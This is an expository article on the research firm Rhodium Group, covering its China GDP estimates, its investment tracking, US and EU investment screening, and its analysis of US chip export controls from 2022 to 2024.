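# Rhodium Group on Chinese technology, semiconductor controls and AI

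## The firm, its funding and its view of China's economy

Rhodium Group is a private research firm that studies China's economy and global energy and climate policy. It has about 70 researchers and is headquartered in New York and Oakland, California. Companies, investors, governments and foundations pay for its work, some of which it publishes for free.

Rhodium's work matters to AI policy because policy decisions depend on facts that are hard to get from official Chinese statistics, such as how many chips Chinese factories can make, how much money the state can spend to support them, and what Chinese companies are buying abroad. Rhodium had collected evidence on China's economy for two decades before it turned to AI. In February 2025, a month after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model, *Silent Saboteurs* (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025) questioned the assumptions behind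 US AI policy. Eighteen months later, *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) compared China with the United States and its allies in eight layers of the AI industry, from raw materials and electricity to chips, models and applications.

### History and business

Daniel Rosen co-founded the firm in 2003. According to Sunnylands' biographical page *Mr. Daniel H. Rosen*, he was senior adviser for international economic policy at the White House in 2000 and 2001, and worked there on China's entry to the World Trade Organization. He also teaches at Columbia University. Rhodium Group gave 2003 as its founding date when it announced a new website, but its *About* page gives 2008.

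Trevor Houser is the other founding partner. Four directors became partners in January 2022, bringing the partnership to seven. One of them, Logan Wright, leads the research on China's financial system. Another, John Larsen, leads the research on US electricity and has since co-written the AI studies. The firm also has offices in Hong Kong and Paris, and later added one in Washington, where Wright now works.

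The China practice sells analysis of China's economy, government policies and financial system. It also builds its own datasets, including the records of Chinese investment abroad for which it first became known in Washington. The energy and climate practice models emissions and power systems. Clients can also commission research on their own questions. The firm publishes notes, longer reports and data tools for free. The tools include ClimateDeck, which covers greenhouse gas emissions, and the Clean Investment Monitor, a joint project with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

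### Independence and funding

Rhodium Group's *Our Principles of Independence* describes the firm's ownership and its rules for research. The partners own the whole firm. It does no lobbying or advocacy and takes no institutional view, so its analysts may disagree with one another. It keeps final editorial control over everything it publishes, and its commercial contracts acknowledge this. Rhodium promises to disclose when a commercial sponsor has helped pay for public research.

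The funding that can be traced fits these rules. *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy* states that the US Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby, commissioned Rhodium Group's 2025 study of the Made in China 2025 programme. The firm's *Thin Ice* (2024), a report on older Chinese chips, has a disclosures section. The Ford Foundation lists a $500,000 grant, approved in May 2025, for research on China's clean-technology investment abroad.

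The rules require Rhodium to disclose commercial funding for its public reports, but not to list the private clients who buy the rest of its work, some of whom may have a stake in the same questions. The ban on advocacy also applies only to Rhodium, not to its sponsors. According to index.vn's *US Chamber of Commerce warns that China's expanding industrial policy could deepen global supply chain risks*, the Chamber used its foreword to a later Rhodium report to issue its own warning about Chinese policy. In such a case, editorial control protects the report's conclusions but does less to protect the choice of subject, since sponsors pay for the subjects they want studied.

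### Policy tools and chip terms

Governments have three main tools for limiting the flow of technology to China. Inbound investment screening lets a government review and, if necessary, block a foreign purchase of a domestic company. In the United States, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) does this screening. It deals mainly with foreign direct investment (FDI), which gives a foreign owner a lasting stake in a business. Outbound investment screening restricts what a country's own citizens and firms may finance abroad in sensitive technology. Export controls bar the sale of a good, technology or service to certain countries or users without a government licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces US export controls. It also keeps the Entity List of foreign organisations that may not receive US technology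 without a licence.

The export controls that matter most for AI concern chips. Training and running AI models takes computing power, or compute, which comes from logic chips, the chips that do calculations. Manufacturers make these on a process node, a generation of chipmaking technology named in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer and denser chips. The US defined legacy chips in 2023 as those made on nodes of 28 nanometres or larger. Lithography machines print the circuits onto silicon. China can buy some of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines but none of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that the newest nodes require. AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that supplies data fast enough to keep them running without delays. MERICS's *China's drive toward self-reliance* describes how US and allied controls now cover the most advanced AI processors,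 their memory, and the equipment and software for making both.

### Stalled reform and slower growth

How much these controls hurt China depends partly on how rich it is and how well it uses its money, and Rosen has held a distinctive view on this for more than a decade. His view starts from the Communist Party leadership's pledge in November 2013 to give the market a "decisive" role in the economy. He analysed the plan at length in *Avoiding the Blind Alley* (2014). The Atlantic Council's *End of the Line* (2024), which Rosen co-wrote, concludes that officials reformed in earnest until 2015 and had stalled by 2016.

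The harm from stalling is visible in credit. State shareholders own about 40% of China's ten largest financial institutions, weighted by market value, against 3 to 4% in comparable market economies. Banks favour state-owned companies, private firms find it harder to compete, and each yuan of lending produces less growth. A property boom added to growth until 2021, but according to Rosen, nothing replaced it when it collapsed. Rosen and Wright have made this case to a wider public in two *Foreign Affairs* articles, "How America Should React to China's Economic Slowdown" (2023) and "China's Economic Collision Course" (2024).

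If this is right, China cannot be growing at the 5% a year that Beijing reports. Rhodium tests the official number by rebuilding gross domestic product (GDP) from the spending side, as the sum of household consumption, government consumption, investment and net exports. For each part it looks for data that seem harder to massage than the headline. Rhodium Group's *China's Economy* (2025), dated 22 December, shows the method at work:

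- Household consumption added 1.7 percentage points to growth in 2025, judging by retail sales after adjustment for prices.
- Government consumption added about 0.4 points, half of what official data imply, because budget spending had risen by only 1.4%.
- Net exports added 1.7 points, on the evidence of trade volumes and prices.

These come to 3.8 points. Rhodium's total for the year was 2.5 to 3.0%, so investment must have subtracted roughly 0.8 to 1.3 points.

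The table compares Rhodium's figures with the official ones. Econbrowser's *Official GDP vs. Alternatives* (2026) gives the official figure for all of 2025, and China Daily's *Real growth story unfolds beyond aggregate numbers* (2026) gives the latest official figure. The Standard's *China economy grew below 3 pc in 2025* reported Rhodium's forecast for 2026.

| Year | Official growth | Rhodium's figure |
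|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3% | Below zero |
| 2023 | About 5% | 1.5 to 2.0% at best |
| 2024 | 5.0% | 2.4 to 2.8% |
| 2025 | 5.0% | 2.5 to 3.0% |
| 2026 | 4.6% (first three quarters) | 1 to 2.5% (forecast) |

By Rhodium's reckoning the gaps had added up by 2025 to an economy about 11% smaller than the official one.

Most of the dispute is about investment. According to official accounts, investment added 0.9 percentage points to growth in the third quarter of 2025, but the government's own survey showed fixed-asset investment falling by 8% in the same quarter. Rhodium finds the two impossible to reconcile. It does not trust the survey either, because it thinks the survey missed the property collapse for years and then fell suspiciously fast. It relies instead on other evidence, such as new housing starts more than 75% below their 2021 peak and record-low growth in bank lending. This evidence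 makes a fall in investment very plausible but does not establish its size. Rhodium also argues that no economy on record has grown at 5% through years of persistent deflation, and China had by then seen ten straight quarters of falling prices.

Some Chinese economists agree. Gao Shanwen, a former adviser to top officials, said in 2024 that growth was probably averaging around 2%, and the authorities disciplined him for it (The Straits Times, *Top China economist who questioned official GDP data dies at age 54*, 2026).

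The best case for the official figures comes from the US Federal Reserve. In *Is China Really Growing at 5 Percent?*, Barcelona, Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues (2025) built an alternative measure of growth from a large set of indicators, including industrial production, retail sales, property data and other countries' reported exports to China. They used a dynamic factor model, which extracts the movement that many data series share. For the 2010s, their findings support the sceptics. The alternative measure fell by 5 points between early 2014 and early 2015 while official growth hardly moved, the same unnatural smoothness that Rhodium Group's *China's GDP* had criticised in 2019. From 2020 onwards, however, the two measures move closely together, and both put growth at around 5% in late 2024. The Fed economists think that exports and industrial policy kept factories busy enough to make up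 for weak consumer spending and the property slump.

This is serious evidence, but it has a limitation central to the argument. Barcelona and colleagues assume that official GDP is a good guide to the long-run trend, and they use the other indicators only to correct fluctuations around it. The model would have trouble detecting a steady overstatement of two or three points a year because it could become part of the trend. Their data also stop at the end of 2024. Growth in manufacturing investment, which they name as one source of the demand that kept factories going, then slowed from 9.2% in 2024 to 1.9% in the first eleven months of 2025.

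Other estimates lie in between. Liberty Street Economics (2025), the New York Fed's research blog, found that growth from 2021 to 2024 was only moderately slower than reported. The Bank of Finland's research institute, which Econbrowser quotes, put growth in 2025 about one percentage point below the official figure, or near 4%. The official figure for 2025 therefore probably overstates growth to some extent, and Rhodium's estimate is at the low end of a wide range.

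### China Pathfinder

In 2021, Rhodium and the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, launched China Pathfinder to try to measure directly whether China is becoming more like a market economy, which growth rates don't show. The project scores six features: the financial system, market competition, innovation, and openness to trade, to direct investment and to portfolio investment (foreign purchases of shares and bonds). It compares China with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States.

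Each feature has several indicators. For each indicator, researchers take a country's value, subtract the lowest value that any country recorded in any year, divide by the difference between the highest and lowest values, and multiply by ten. A feature's score, from 0 to 10, is the simple average of its indicators.

The last annual scorecard of the project's four-year funding cycle appeared in October 2024 and covers 2023. China was closer to the other ten countries than in 2010 on all six features, but on at least two of them much of the change came from the other countries' decline. Half of China's indicators fell slightly in 2023. Its financial score rose from 3.5 to 4.4, largely because lenders had cut back after the property crash, and passed those of Italy and Spain for the first time. China scored lowest for openness to portfolio investment, at 1.2, followed by South Korea at 5.9.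 Year-to-year changes are somewhat uncertain because ten of the 29 data series behind the scores had become unavailable or late.

Only the scorecard's innovation score bears on AI, and it is a poor predictor of a country's ability to build strong AI models. China received 2.5, while the average for the market economies is given as 4 in one place and 5.6 in another. Foreign payments for the use of Chinese intellectual property were worth 0.06% of GDP, a tenth of the average elsewhere, and the scorecard described the mood at China's innovative firms as sombre. Three months later, DeepSeek released R1. The indicators leave out subsidies and state investment funds. They mostly measure distance from market practice, which evidently does not prevent a country from building strong AI models.

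### Paying for technology

Rosen and his co-authors nonetheless expect slow growth and a weak financial system to limit what China can spend on technology. Research and development spending was 2.55% of GDP in 2022 and did not rise in 2023, while the same budgets also had to cover pensions, health care and local debts. In *China's Financial and Fiscal Decay*, Wright (2026) judged that the banks and the budget were becoming less able to support domestic growth, leaving the economy far more dependent on exports. In *China's "New" Strategic Industries Will Not Produce 5% Growth* (2026), Rhodium Group does not expect the favoured industries of AI, robotics, electric cars, batteries and solar power, even combined, to solve the growth problem by themselves.

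Slow growth limits Beijing's total spending but would not necessarily leave it short of money for AI chips, because a government can protect its top priorities for a long time. The 2025 budget figures suggest this pattern, with central government spending up 6.2% and local government spending up 0.6%. Funding is likely to tighten for local subsidies and ordinary start-ups well before it does for a national chip programme.

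Rhodium Group's *The Strategic Logic of China's Economic Data* (2025) argues that multinational companies lobby against their own governments' export controls partly because they expect the Chinese market to keep growing. If they stopped believing that China's economy was growing at 5%, they would resist the controls less, and other countries would be more willing to enforce American rules. This gives Beijing a reason to keep reporting 5% growth, although Rhodium thinks China's leaders probably do not know the true figure.

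## Tracking investment and the laws that screen it, from 2011

In the late 2000s, Chinese companies started to buy and build businesses in the United States, but official statistics recorded little of it. Rosen and his Rhodium colleague Thilo Hanemann compiled their own record from individual transactions and published it in 2011 in the Wilson Center's *An American Open Door*. They found 230 deals worth $11.7 billion between 2003 and 2010. Acquisitions made up about three-quarters of the value, and the rest was greenfield investment (new factories, offices and laboratories).

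Rosen and Hanemann urged the United States to keep welcoming Chinese capital and to screen it only for security threats. Over the next fifteen years, the United States and Europe tightened their investment rules several times, and officials and researchers regularly used Rhodium's deal counts in debating them.

### Counting deals

Government statistics on FDI are part of the balance of payments, the record of all money that crosses a country's borders, and they usually credit an investment to the last place the money came from. Chinese companies often route money through Hong Kong or the Cayman Islands, so much of their investment is attributed to those places instead of China. Tax planning and loans between a parent company and its subsidiaries also change the totals even when nobody has bought or built anything.

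Rhodium starts with the business that an investor buys or builds, then looks for the investor's ultimate owner. *Two-Way Street* (Hanemann, Rosen and colleagues, 2021) counts a purchase if it gives the buyer at least 10% of a company, the usual threshold for direct investment. It counts a new or expanded facility once construction has begun. It leaves out deals worth less than $1 million and deals announced but not completed.

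The purchase of Smithfield Foods, the largest US pork producer, shows how much the methods can differ. Shuanghui International, the Hong Kong-based holding company of a Chinese meat group, bought Smithfield in 2013 for $7.1 billion. About $4.7 billion was for the shares, and the rest was debt that Shuanghui took over.

- A deal count at the headline price adds $7.1 billion to China's total.
- A count of payments that traces the ultimate owner adds $4.7 billion at most, because no money crosses a border for the debt.
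- A count of payments by direct purchaser adds nothing to China's total, because the buyer of record is not in mainland China.

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) classifies investment by direct purchaser in its standard series, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission explained in *Trends in Chinese Investment in the United States* (2013). The BEA reported $219 million of new Chinese investment for 2012, while Rhodium reported $6.7 billion. The table compares estimates of the total Chinese investment accumulated by the end of that year. The official figures come from Rhodium Group's *New Realities in the US-China Investment Relationship* (2014), a joint report with the US Chamber of Commerce, and the private figures come from the commission.

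| Source | What it measures | Chinese FDI in the US, end of 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| BEA | Holdings, by direct purchaser | $5.2 billion |
| BEA | Holdings, by ultimate owner | $10.5 billion |
| China's Ministry of Commerce | Holdings, largely from project approvals | $17.1 billion |
| Rhodium | Deals since 2000 | $23.1 billion |
| Derek Scissors, Heritage Foundation | Investment since 2005 | $54.2 billion |

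Tracing investment to its ultimate owner doubles the BEA's own figure, so offshore routing explains a good part of the gap. Some of the rest arises because a running total of deals does not subtract businesses that investors later sell or write off. The difference between Rhodium's and Scissors's figures shows how much private estimates depend on definitions. Rhodium's method is better for tracking what Chinese companies are buying now, in which industries and under whose ownership, than for measuring how much they own in total.

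### The rise and fall of Chinese investment in the United States

In 2016 Rhodium and the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a nonprofit that promotes cooperation between the two countries, began publishing a count of investment in both directions. Dawn's *US-China ties deeper than thought* reported their first results, for 1990 to 2015. Chinese companies had made 1,200 investments in the United States worth $64 billion, at least three times the US Commerce Department's estimate. American companies had made nearly 6,700 in China worth $228 billion, also about three times the official figures.

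Chinese investment in the United States was then near its peak. It had averaged well below $1 billion a year before 2010 and reached $14 billion in 2013. Beijing loosened its controls on outbound investment in 2014, and Chinese companies bought American hotels, cinemas and technology firms on an unprecedented scale.

| Year | Chinese FDI in the US | US FDI in China |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $46 billion | about $14 billion |
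| 2017 | $29 billion | $14 billion |
| 2018 | $5.4 billion | $13 billion |
| 2019 | $6.3 billion | $13.1 billion |
| 2020 | $7.2 billion | $8.7 billion |

These figures include only new investment. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Two-Way Street* (2019) put the 2018 total at minus $8 billion after subtracting the assets that Chinese owners sold.

Chinese investment in the US never recovered from its decline after the mid-2010s peak. In *Why Chinese FDI in the US Won't Rebound*, Meyer, Hanemann and colleagues (2026) found less than $3 billion of newly announced projects in 2025, the lowest total since that peak. More than half of the Chinese clean-technology investment announced since 2022 had stalled or collapsed by early 2026. The 2025 total is approximate at best. The same note lists a $3 billion plan by GE Appliances, owned by China's Haier, so Rhodium presumably spreads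 such expansions over several years or leaves part of them out.

The note also gives a peak of almost $60 billion, well above the earlier $46 billion, and does not explain the change. Rhodium now uses a larger database, its *China Cross-Border Monitor*, which tracks more than half a million investments worldwide, and this may account for the difference. Joining the old series to the new one will exaggerate or understate the fall.

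Official surveys confirm the fall. According to Rhodium Group's *Vanishing Act*, the BEA recorded an average of only $667 million a year in new Chinese investment between 2019 and 2022. Chinese-owned companies employed 229,000 people in the United States in 2017. Meyer and colleagues put the figure at 126,000 in 2022.

It is harder to say how much of this decline was caused by US screening. Annual investment had already fallen by $17 billion in 2017, the year before Congress strengthened CFIUS. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Two-Way Street* (2018) attributed that drop to both governments. Beijing had tightened its capital controls and cracked down on heavily indebted private buyers, while CFIUS was using its existing powers more strictly. US policy probably did more to keep investment low afterwards. Rhodium Group points out that Chinese investment fell further in the United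 States, and stayed down for longer, than in other advanced economies. Screening was only one cause of that difference, since Washington had also imposed tariffs and excluded Chinese companies from many subsidies.

### Venture capital and the 2018 law

Direct investment figures miss venture capital, which matters more for new technology. Venture capital funds usually take small stakes in young companies over successive funding rounds. A fund that owns 3% of a start-up, far below the threshold for direct investment, may still get a board seat or a close look at the technology.

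Rhodium keeps venture capital in a separate dataset, whatever the size of the stake. It identifies a fund's nationality by who owns the general partner, the firm that decides where the money goes. Companies often disclose the size of a round but not what each investor paid. In those cases Rhodium divides the total equally among the known investors. If two of the ten investors in a $100 million round are Chinese, it counts $20 million as Chinese. This can overstate or understate the Chinese share, because the lead investor usually pays more than the others. Rhodium counts rounds of unknown size as zero, which lowers the total.

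By this measure, Chinese venture investment in US start-ups passed $1 billion a year after 2014 and peaked at $4.7 billion in 2018. It fell to $2.3 billion in 2019 and rose to $3.2 billion in 2020. Chinese investors joined 249 funding rounds in 2020, more than half of them in health and biotechnology and only 26 in information and communications technology. Rhodium classifies start-ups by what customers use their products for, so some AI companies fall outside that last category.

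Michael Brown and Pavneet Singh reported a more alarming figure in a January 2018 study from the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, the Pentagon's office for working with Silicon Valley. They found that Chinese investors had taken part in 10 to 16% of US venture deals between 2015 and 2017. Their share counts every deal with a Chinese investor, so the $100 million round above would count as one full deal, while Rhodium would attribute a fifth of the money to China. Both figures can be right. The Pentagon's is more useful for judging access to technology, since a small investor may learn as much as a large one. Rhodium's is better for judging dependence on Chinese money, and it shows that American start-ups did not depend on it very much.

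Congress was mainly worried about access, and in August 2018 it passed the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA). Until then CFIUS could review a deal only if it gave a foreign investor control of a US business. FIRRMA let it also review smaller stakes in companies that handle critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, if the stake brings a board seat, access to non-public technical information or a say in important decisions. The law also made some filings compulsory and extended reviews to property deals near military sites.

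Chinese venture investment in the US halved in the year after FIRRMA passed. The law may not explain all of the drop, because US venture investment in China fell even faster that year, from $19.6 billion to $5 billion, though no American law restricted it. Cooler technology markets may have contributed to both declines. The Chinese total then grew in 2020 despite the new rules, because a few large rounds made up for the smaller number of deals.

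Rhodium's contribution to the debate is partly documented. Hanemann testified in May 2013 to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The commission quoted him in its report that year and relied on Rhodium for breakdowns by state, industry and type of owner. The BEA could not provide company-level data, which it must keep confidential by law. The commission and Rhodium issued a joint study in 2016, and the commission's *Hearing on Chinese Investment in the United States* (2017) lists Hanemann as a witness that January, ten months before senators introduced FIRRMA. Figures from data trackers in general "often drive the policy debate", according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Global Investments*.

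This record shows that congressional advisers used Rhodium's evidence, but not that the evidence shaped FIRRMA. In 2014 Rhodium had advised Congress to limit CFIUS reviews to narrow security concerns and to reject any test of economic benefit. FIRRMA kept national security as the only test but considerably widened the range of deals under review.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Commercial Relations* (2019) warned that Chinese venture capital had held steadier than direct investment in 2018 and was going into early-stage advanced technology. Rhodium's figures support this for 2018, but by the time the warning appeared in November 2019, the venture total was on its way to halving.

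### Europe and its screening rules

Rhodium has published similar counts for Europe with the German institute MERICS since 2015. In the first joint report, *Chinese FDI in Europe and Germany*, Hanemann and Huotari (2015) found more than 1,000 deals worth over €46 billion between 2000 and 2014. They also cited a projection that China's foreign assets would triple to almost $20 trillion by 2020 if Beijing fully freed capital flows. They thought most of the promised financial reforms were on track. Beijing instead tightened its capital controls, an early consequence of the stalled reform that Rosen later described.

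Chinese investment in Europe exceeded €40 billion a year in 2016 and 2017, according to *China's direct investments in Europe rose significantly last year* (2026), a note from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute. It then fell for years, as Chinese investment in the United States did, but only in Europe has it since risen again. *Chinese Investment Rises to 7-Year High* (Kratz, Mischer and colleagues, 2026) puts the 2025 total for the EU and the United Kingdom at €16.8 billion, up 67% in a year and more than five times the US figure. Greenfield investment reached a record €8.9 billion. Hungary received the most, €3.9 billion, nearly all of it for electric cars and batteries.

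The recovery may not last, as newly announced greenfield projects fell from €16.9 billion in 2023 to €5.2 billion in 2025. Kratz and colleagues expect Chinese companies to favour exports, since they have spare factories at home and a cheap currency. Completed investment will lag behind the announcements because factories already under construction take several years to finish.

Little of this money went into computing. Greenfield investment in information and communications technology was €592 million in 2025, including TikTok's data centre in Finland, a plant in Hamburg for the chipmaker Nexperia and a phone-equipment factory in France that Huawei had finished but not yet opened. Rhodium's investment figures for data centres abroad show where Chinese companies are building and how much they spend, but not how many AI chips a centre holds or who uses them.

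The EU has tightened its screening in the meantime, although national governments still decide each case. In December 2025 EU negotiators agreed on a revised regulation with three main changes:

- Every member state must have a screening system, and it must cover semiconductors, quantum technologies and AI, among other sectors.
- The rules extend to investments by European companies that foreign owners control, which closes a route around the old system.
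- A government that disagrees with the Commission or another member state about a deal must explain why.

A proposal to let the Commission override national decisions failed because the member states opposed it. Hanemann and Huotari had called for closer coordination of security reviews ten years earlier. The reform moves in that direction, but this does not show that their advice influenced it. The evidence that Europeans use Rhodium's data is stronger. For example, the Centre for European Reform's *Europe's door to Chinese tech investment is still ajar* (2026) draws on its figures for Chinese purchases of European chip and software companies.

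Governments have also begun to reopen deals they once allowed. Rhodium Group's *The Clawback* (March 2025) uses "clawback" to describe policies that make it untenable for Chinese owners to keep a strategic asset. Seven months later, the Dutch government intervened at Nexperia, which the Chinese company Wingtech owned, and a court placed the company under outside management. The note was a good early call, though it drew on signs that had appeared over the previous year.

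### US money in Chinese AI and chips

American investors have financed Chinese technology on a much larger scale than Chinese investors have financed American start-ups. Hanemann and colleagues found that US venture firms had invested in at least a third of all venture-backed Chinese start-ups. In 2021 US senators proposed the National Critical Capabilities Defense Act, which would have set up a committee under the US Trade Representative to screen US investments abroad. The bill covered critical supply chains as well as sensitive technology.

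In January 2022, *An Outbound Investment Screening Regime for the United States?*, by Rhodium Group and the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, used Rhodium's records of past deals to estimate that the bill would have covered up to 43% of US direct investments in China over two decades. By value, the share was 45% of $243 billion, or about $109 billion, according to the South China Morning Post's *US-China investment risk slowdown under Senate proposal*. These are upper estimates of the deals the committee could have reviewed, and it might have blocked only a few of them. The estimates still showed that the bill reached far beyond AI and chips.

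The study appeared the day after House leaders included the proposal in their own China bill, according to Bloomberg's *U.S. Investment Review Likely to Impact Firms Already in China*. The Atlantic Council's *Sand in the Silicon*, a paper on how to design such controls, cited the study in September 2022. By then Congress had dropped the proposal from the final law, but no public record connects that decision to Rhodium's estimate.

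President Biden took a narrower approach in an August 2023 executive order. It directed the Treasury to ban some investments in semiconductors, quantum technologies and AI, and to require notification of others. Rhodium Group's *Big Strides in a Small Yard* predicted that the scope would grow, because Congress was pressing for more and notifications would give officials new information. It named biotechnology and autonomous vehicles as possible additions. It also noted that US investment in China was already declining.

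*Statement for the Record* (Bauerle Danzman, 2024) also shows the decline. It uses figures from the private-market database PitchBook and finds that US investment in China in 2023, excluding greenfield projects, was 30% of its 2021 value. The Treasury's rule took effect on 2 January 2025, so the rule itself cannot have caused this fall, although some investors may have pulled back because they expected restrictions. The rule bans investment in Chinese developers of AI models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and requires notification above 10²³.

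The Trump administration proposed widening the outbound investment programme in February 2025. Rhodium Group's *How Many PRC Issuers Could Be Affected by Expanded AFIP Outbound Investment* (2025) searched the filings of 5,396 companies listed in mainland China for work in the fields under consideration, which by then included biotechnology, aerospace and advanced manufacturing. The defence act that President Trump signed in December 2025 wrote outbound screening into law with a shorter list, adding supercomputing and hypersonic weapons to the original three fields. The scope grew, as Rhodium had expected, but the statute does not name biotechnology. The Treasury has until March 2027 to issue the new regulations, and its 2025 rule applies until they replace it.

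## Chip export controls, older chips and subsidies, 2022 to 2025

On 7 October 2022, BIS restricted the sale to China of the most powerful AI chips, such as Nvidia's A100, and of equipment for making advanced chips. The equipment rules applied to factories that made logic chips at 16/14 nanometres or below, or the denser types of memory chip. BIS also barred US citizens and residents from helping such factories without a licence, and extended parts of the rules to foreign goods made with American technology. It tightened the controls in October 2023 and again in December 2024.

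Rhodium analysed each round of export controls soon after it was announced, and prepared three of its notes with the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung. It also studied older chips, which the controls did not cover and which Chinese companies could make in any quantity they could afford.

### The cost of the 2022 controls

Rhodium Group's *Freeze-in-Place* estimated that American makers of chip equipment would lose $1.4 to $3 billion a year if BIS applied the rules only to Chinese-owned factories, and $4.6 to $5.2 billion a year if it also applied them to foreign-owned factories in China. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea, which own the largest foreign-owned factories there, had received one-year licences to continue operating them.

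In an appendix, Rhodium Group made the estimate in two ways. The first starts from what four American toolmakers sold in China.

| Company | Sales in China | Low estimate of loss | High estimate of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | $7.5 billion | $0.67 billion | $2.41 billion |
| Lam Research | $5.4 billion | $0.48 billion | $1.73 billion |
| KLA | $2.7 billion | $0.24 billion | $0.85 billion |
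| Teradyne | $0.6 billion | $0.06 billion | $0.20 billion |
| Total | $16.2 billion | $1.4 billion | $5.2 billion |

In Rhodium's estimates, every company loses the same share of its Chinese sales, about 9% in the low estimate and 32% in the high one. The low figure is the share of China's chipmaking capacity in Chinese-owned factories working at 22 nanometres or below (8.8%), and the high figure adds foreign-owned factories at that level. Rhodium set the line at 22 nanometres instead of 14 because 22 is the last node with flat transistors, and a factory there would need restricted equipment for its next upgrade.

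This method assumes that equipment sales are spread evenly over existing capacity, but toolmakers earn the most from factories that are expanding, and equipment for newer nodes costs more. The four companies also sell different machines, so the rules would not have affected them equally.

Rhodium's second method avoids the first problem by using forecasts of factory spending. Chinese-owned factories at 22 nanometres or below had 8.8% of capacity but were forecast to account for 24% of equipment spending in 2022, or $5.1 billion. American companies' share of that was about $3.1 billion, more than twice the low estimate in the table. The $3.1 billion figure is the better guide to a narrow use of the controls.

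Neither method counts sales that toolmakers could redirect to other countries, which would reduce the loss. Rhodium also left out possible costs, including lost sales of chemicals and other materials, companies refusing legal business out of caution, and foreign rivals removing American parts from their machines.

The larger omission was stockpiling. Foreign toolmakers' sales in China reached record levels over the next two years, as Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* reported in December 2024. The average price of China's imported lithography systems rose by more than 200% between early 2022 and early 2024, while the world price of comparable machines from ASML, the Dutch market leader, rose by about 20%. Chinese factories were evidently buying better machines while they could. The estimates measured losses against a world without controls, so record sales do not strictly refute them.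 But the controls caused some of the buying, which may have cancelled out the losses in the short run.

In *Freeze-in-Place*, Rhodium expected memory makers to suffer most, because memory made up 90% of Chinese companies' advanced capacity. That judgement also looks weaker now. BIS put YMTC, China's main maker of flash storage chips, on the Entity List that December, and the company suffered at first. By early 2026, however, YMTC had 13% of the world market, and domestic suppliers reportedly provided more than half of its equipment, according to Goujon and colleagues. Flash storage relies less than other chips on advanced lithography, which made the switch to domestic equipment easier.

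Rhodium also thought Beijing had few ways to retaliate, because restrictions on raw materials would hurt Chinese exports and push customers to find other suppliers. China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, in August 2023 and banned their sale to the United States in December 2024. Goujon and colleagues now treat Chinese control of such materials as one of the main threats to American AI plans.

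### Huawei's phone and the 2023 controls

In spring 2023, Rhodium Group's *Running on Ice* examined which chips Chinese companies could still make freely. It identified microcontrollers (tiny computers that control products such as washing machines and car seats), power chips and sensors, which gain little from smaller nodes. China already had 27% of world capacity at 20 to 45 nanometres and about 30% at 50 to 180 nanometres. Its carmakers and appliance makers wanted suppliers that Washington could not cut off. During the pandemic shortages, the Chinese company GigaDevice had sold microcontrollers that fitted the same sockets as those from Europe's STMicroelectronics, and its microcontroller revenue rose from $122 million to $363 million in a year.

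Rhodium expected Chinese designers of phone processors to remain heavily dependent on foreign foundries, which make chips for other companies. A few months later, Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, China's leading foundry. *Thin Ice*, published in May 2024, states that Rhodium had foreseen the previous spring that Chinese companies could make such chips with DUV machines, but *Running on Ice* contains no such forecast. CSIS, a Washington think tank, took the phone as evidence that China's gap with the world's best chipmakers had shrunk despite the controls.

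Rhodium Group's *All In*, on the rules of 17 October 2023, explains how SMIC could do it and why AI chips would be harder. A DUV machine cannot print the finest circuits in one pass, so chipmakers split the pattern into parts and print them one after another, which is slower and creates more faults. Taiwan's TSMC, the largest foundry, had made iPhone processors this way from 2018.

AI chips suffer more from faults because they are much larger. Rhodium compared two chips that TSMC made at 7 nanometres and assumed 20 random defects on each wafer, the silicon disc from which chips are cut:

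- An iPhone processor measures 98 square millimetres, and 600 fit on a wafer. Twenty defects leave 580 good chips, or 97%.
- Nvidia's A100 measures 826 square millimetres, and 66 fit on a wafer. Twenty defects leave 46 good chips, or 70%.

The number of defects is illustrative, and the calculation assumes that each defect ruins a different chip. Still, it shows why a successful phone did not mean that China could make AI processors cheaply or in large numbers.

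The October 2023 rules were meant to slow both kinds of production. The Netherlands already required licences for DUV machines that can position a wafer to within 1.5 nanometres on each pass, a precision that repeated printing depends on. The new American rules raised the threshold to 2.4 nanometres, which also covered a machine two generations older. They applied even to Dutch machines without American parts, unless the Dutch government adopted equivalent controls.

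BIS also closed a gap in the rules on AI chips. After the 2022 controls, Nvidia had designed the A800 and H800 for China with slower connections between chips to stay just inside the limits. The new rules scored a chip's processing power by multiplying its operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. A chip needed a licence, which BIS would normally refuse, if it scored at least 4,800, or if it scored at least 1,600 and had a performance density of at least 5.92. Performance density is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, and the A100's is 6.04. The density test was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match a banned one.

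Reva Goujon, the Rhodium director who leads much of this work, doubted that Huawei's phone had prompted the rules, which ran to more than 400 pages and were probably almost finished when the phone appeared. She told Jaramillo, in *The latest U.S. chip export controls*, that SMIC would eventually find ways to reach smaller nodes. Slowing SMIC down and raising its costs might be enough for Washington.

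### The controls of December 2024

On 2 December 2024, BIS banned sales to China of HBM2E and later generations of high-bandwidth memory. At the time, no Chinese company could make HBM2E, and Huawei was using Samsung's in its Ascend 910B AI processor. BIS also added 140 companies to the Entity List, including most of China's leading toolmakers. It put the strictest limits on sixteen organisations linked to Huawei and SMIC, barring foreign suppliers from selling them products that relied on American technology.

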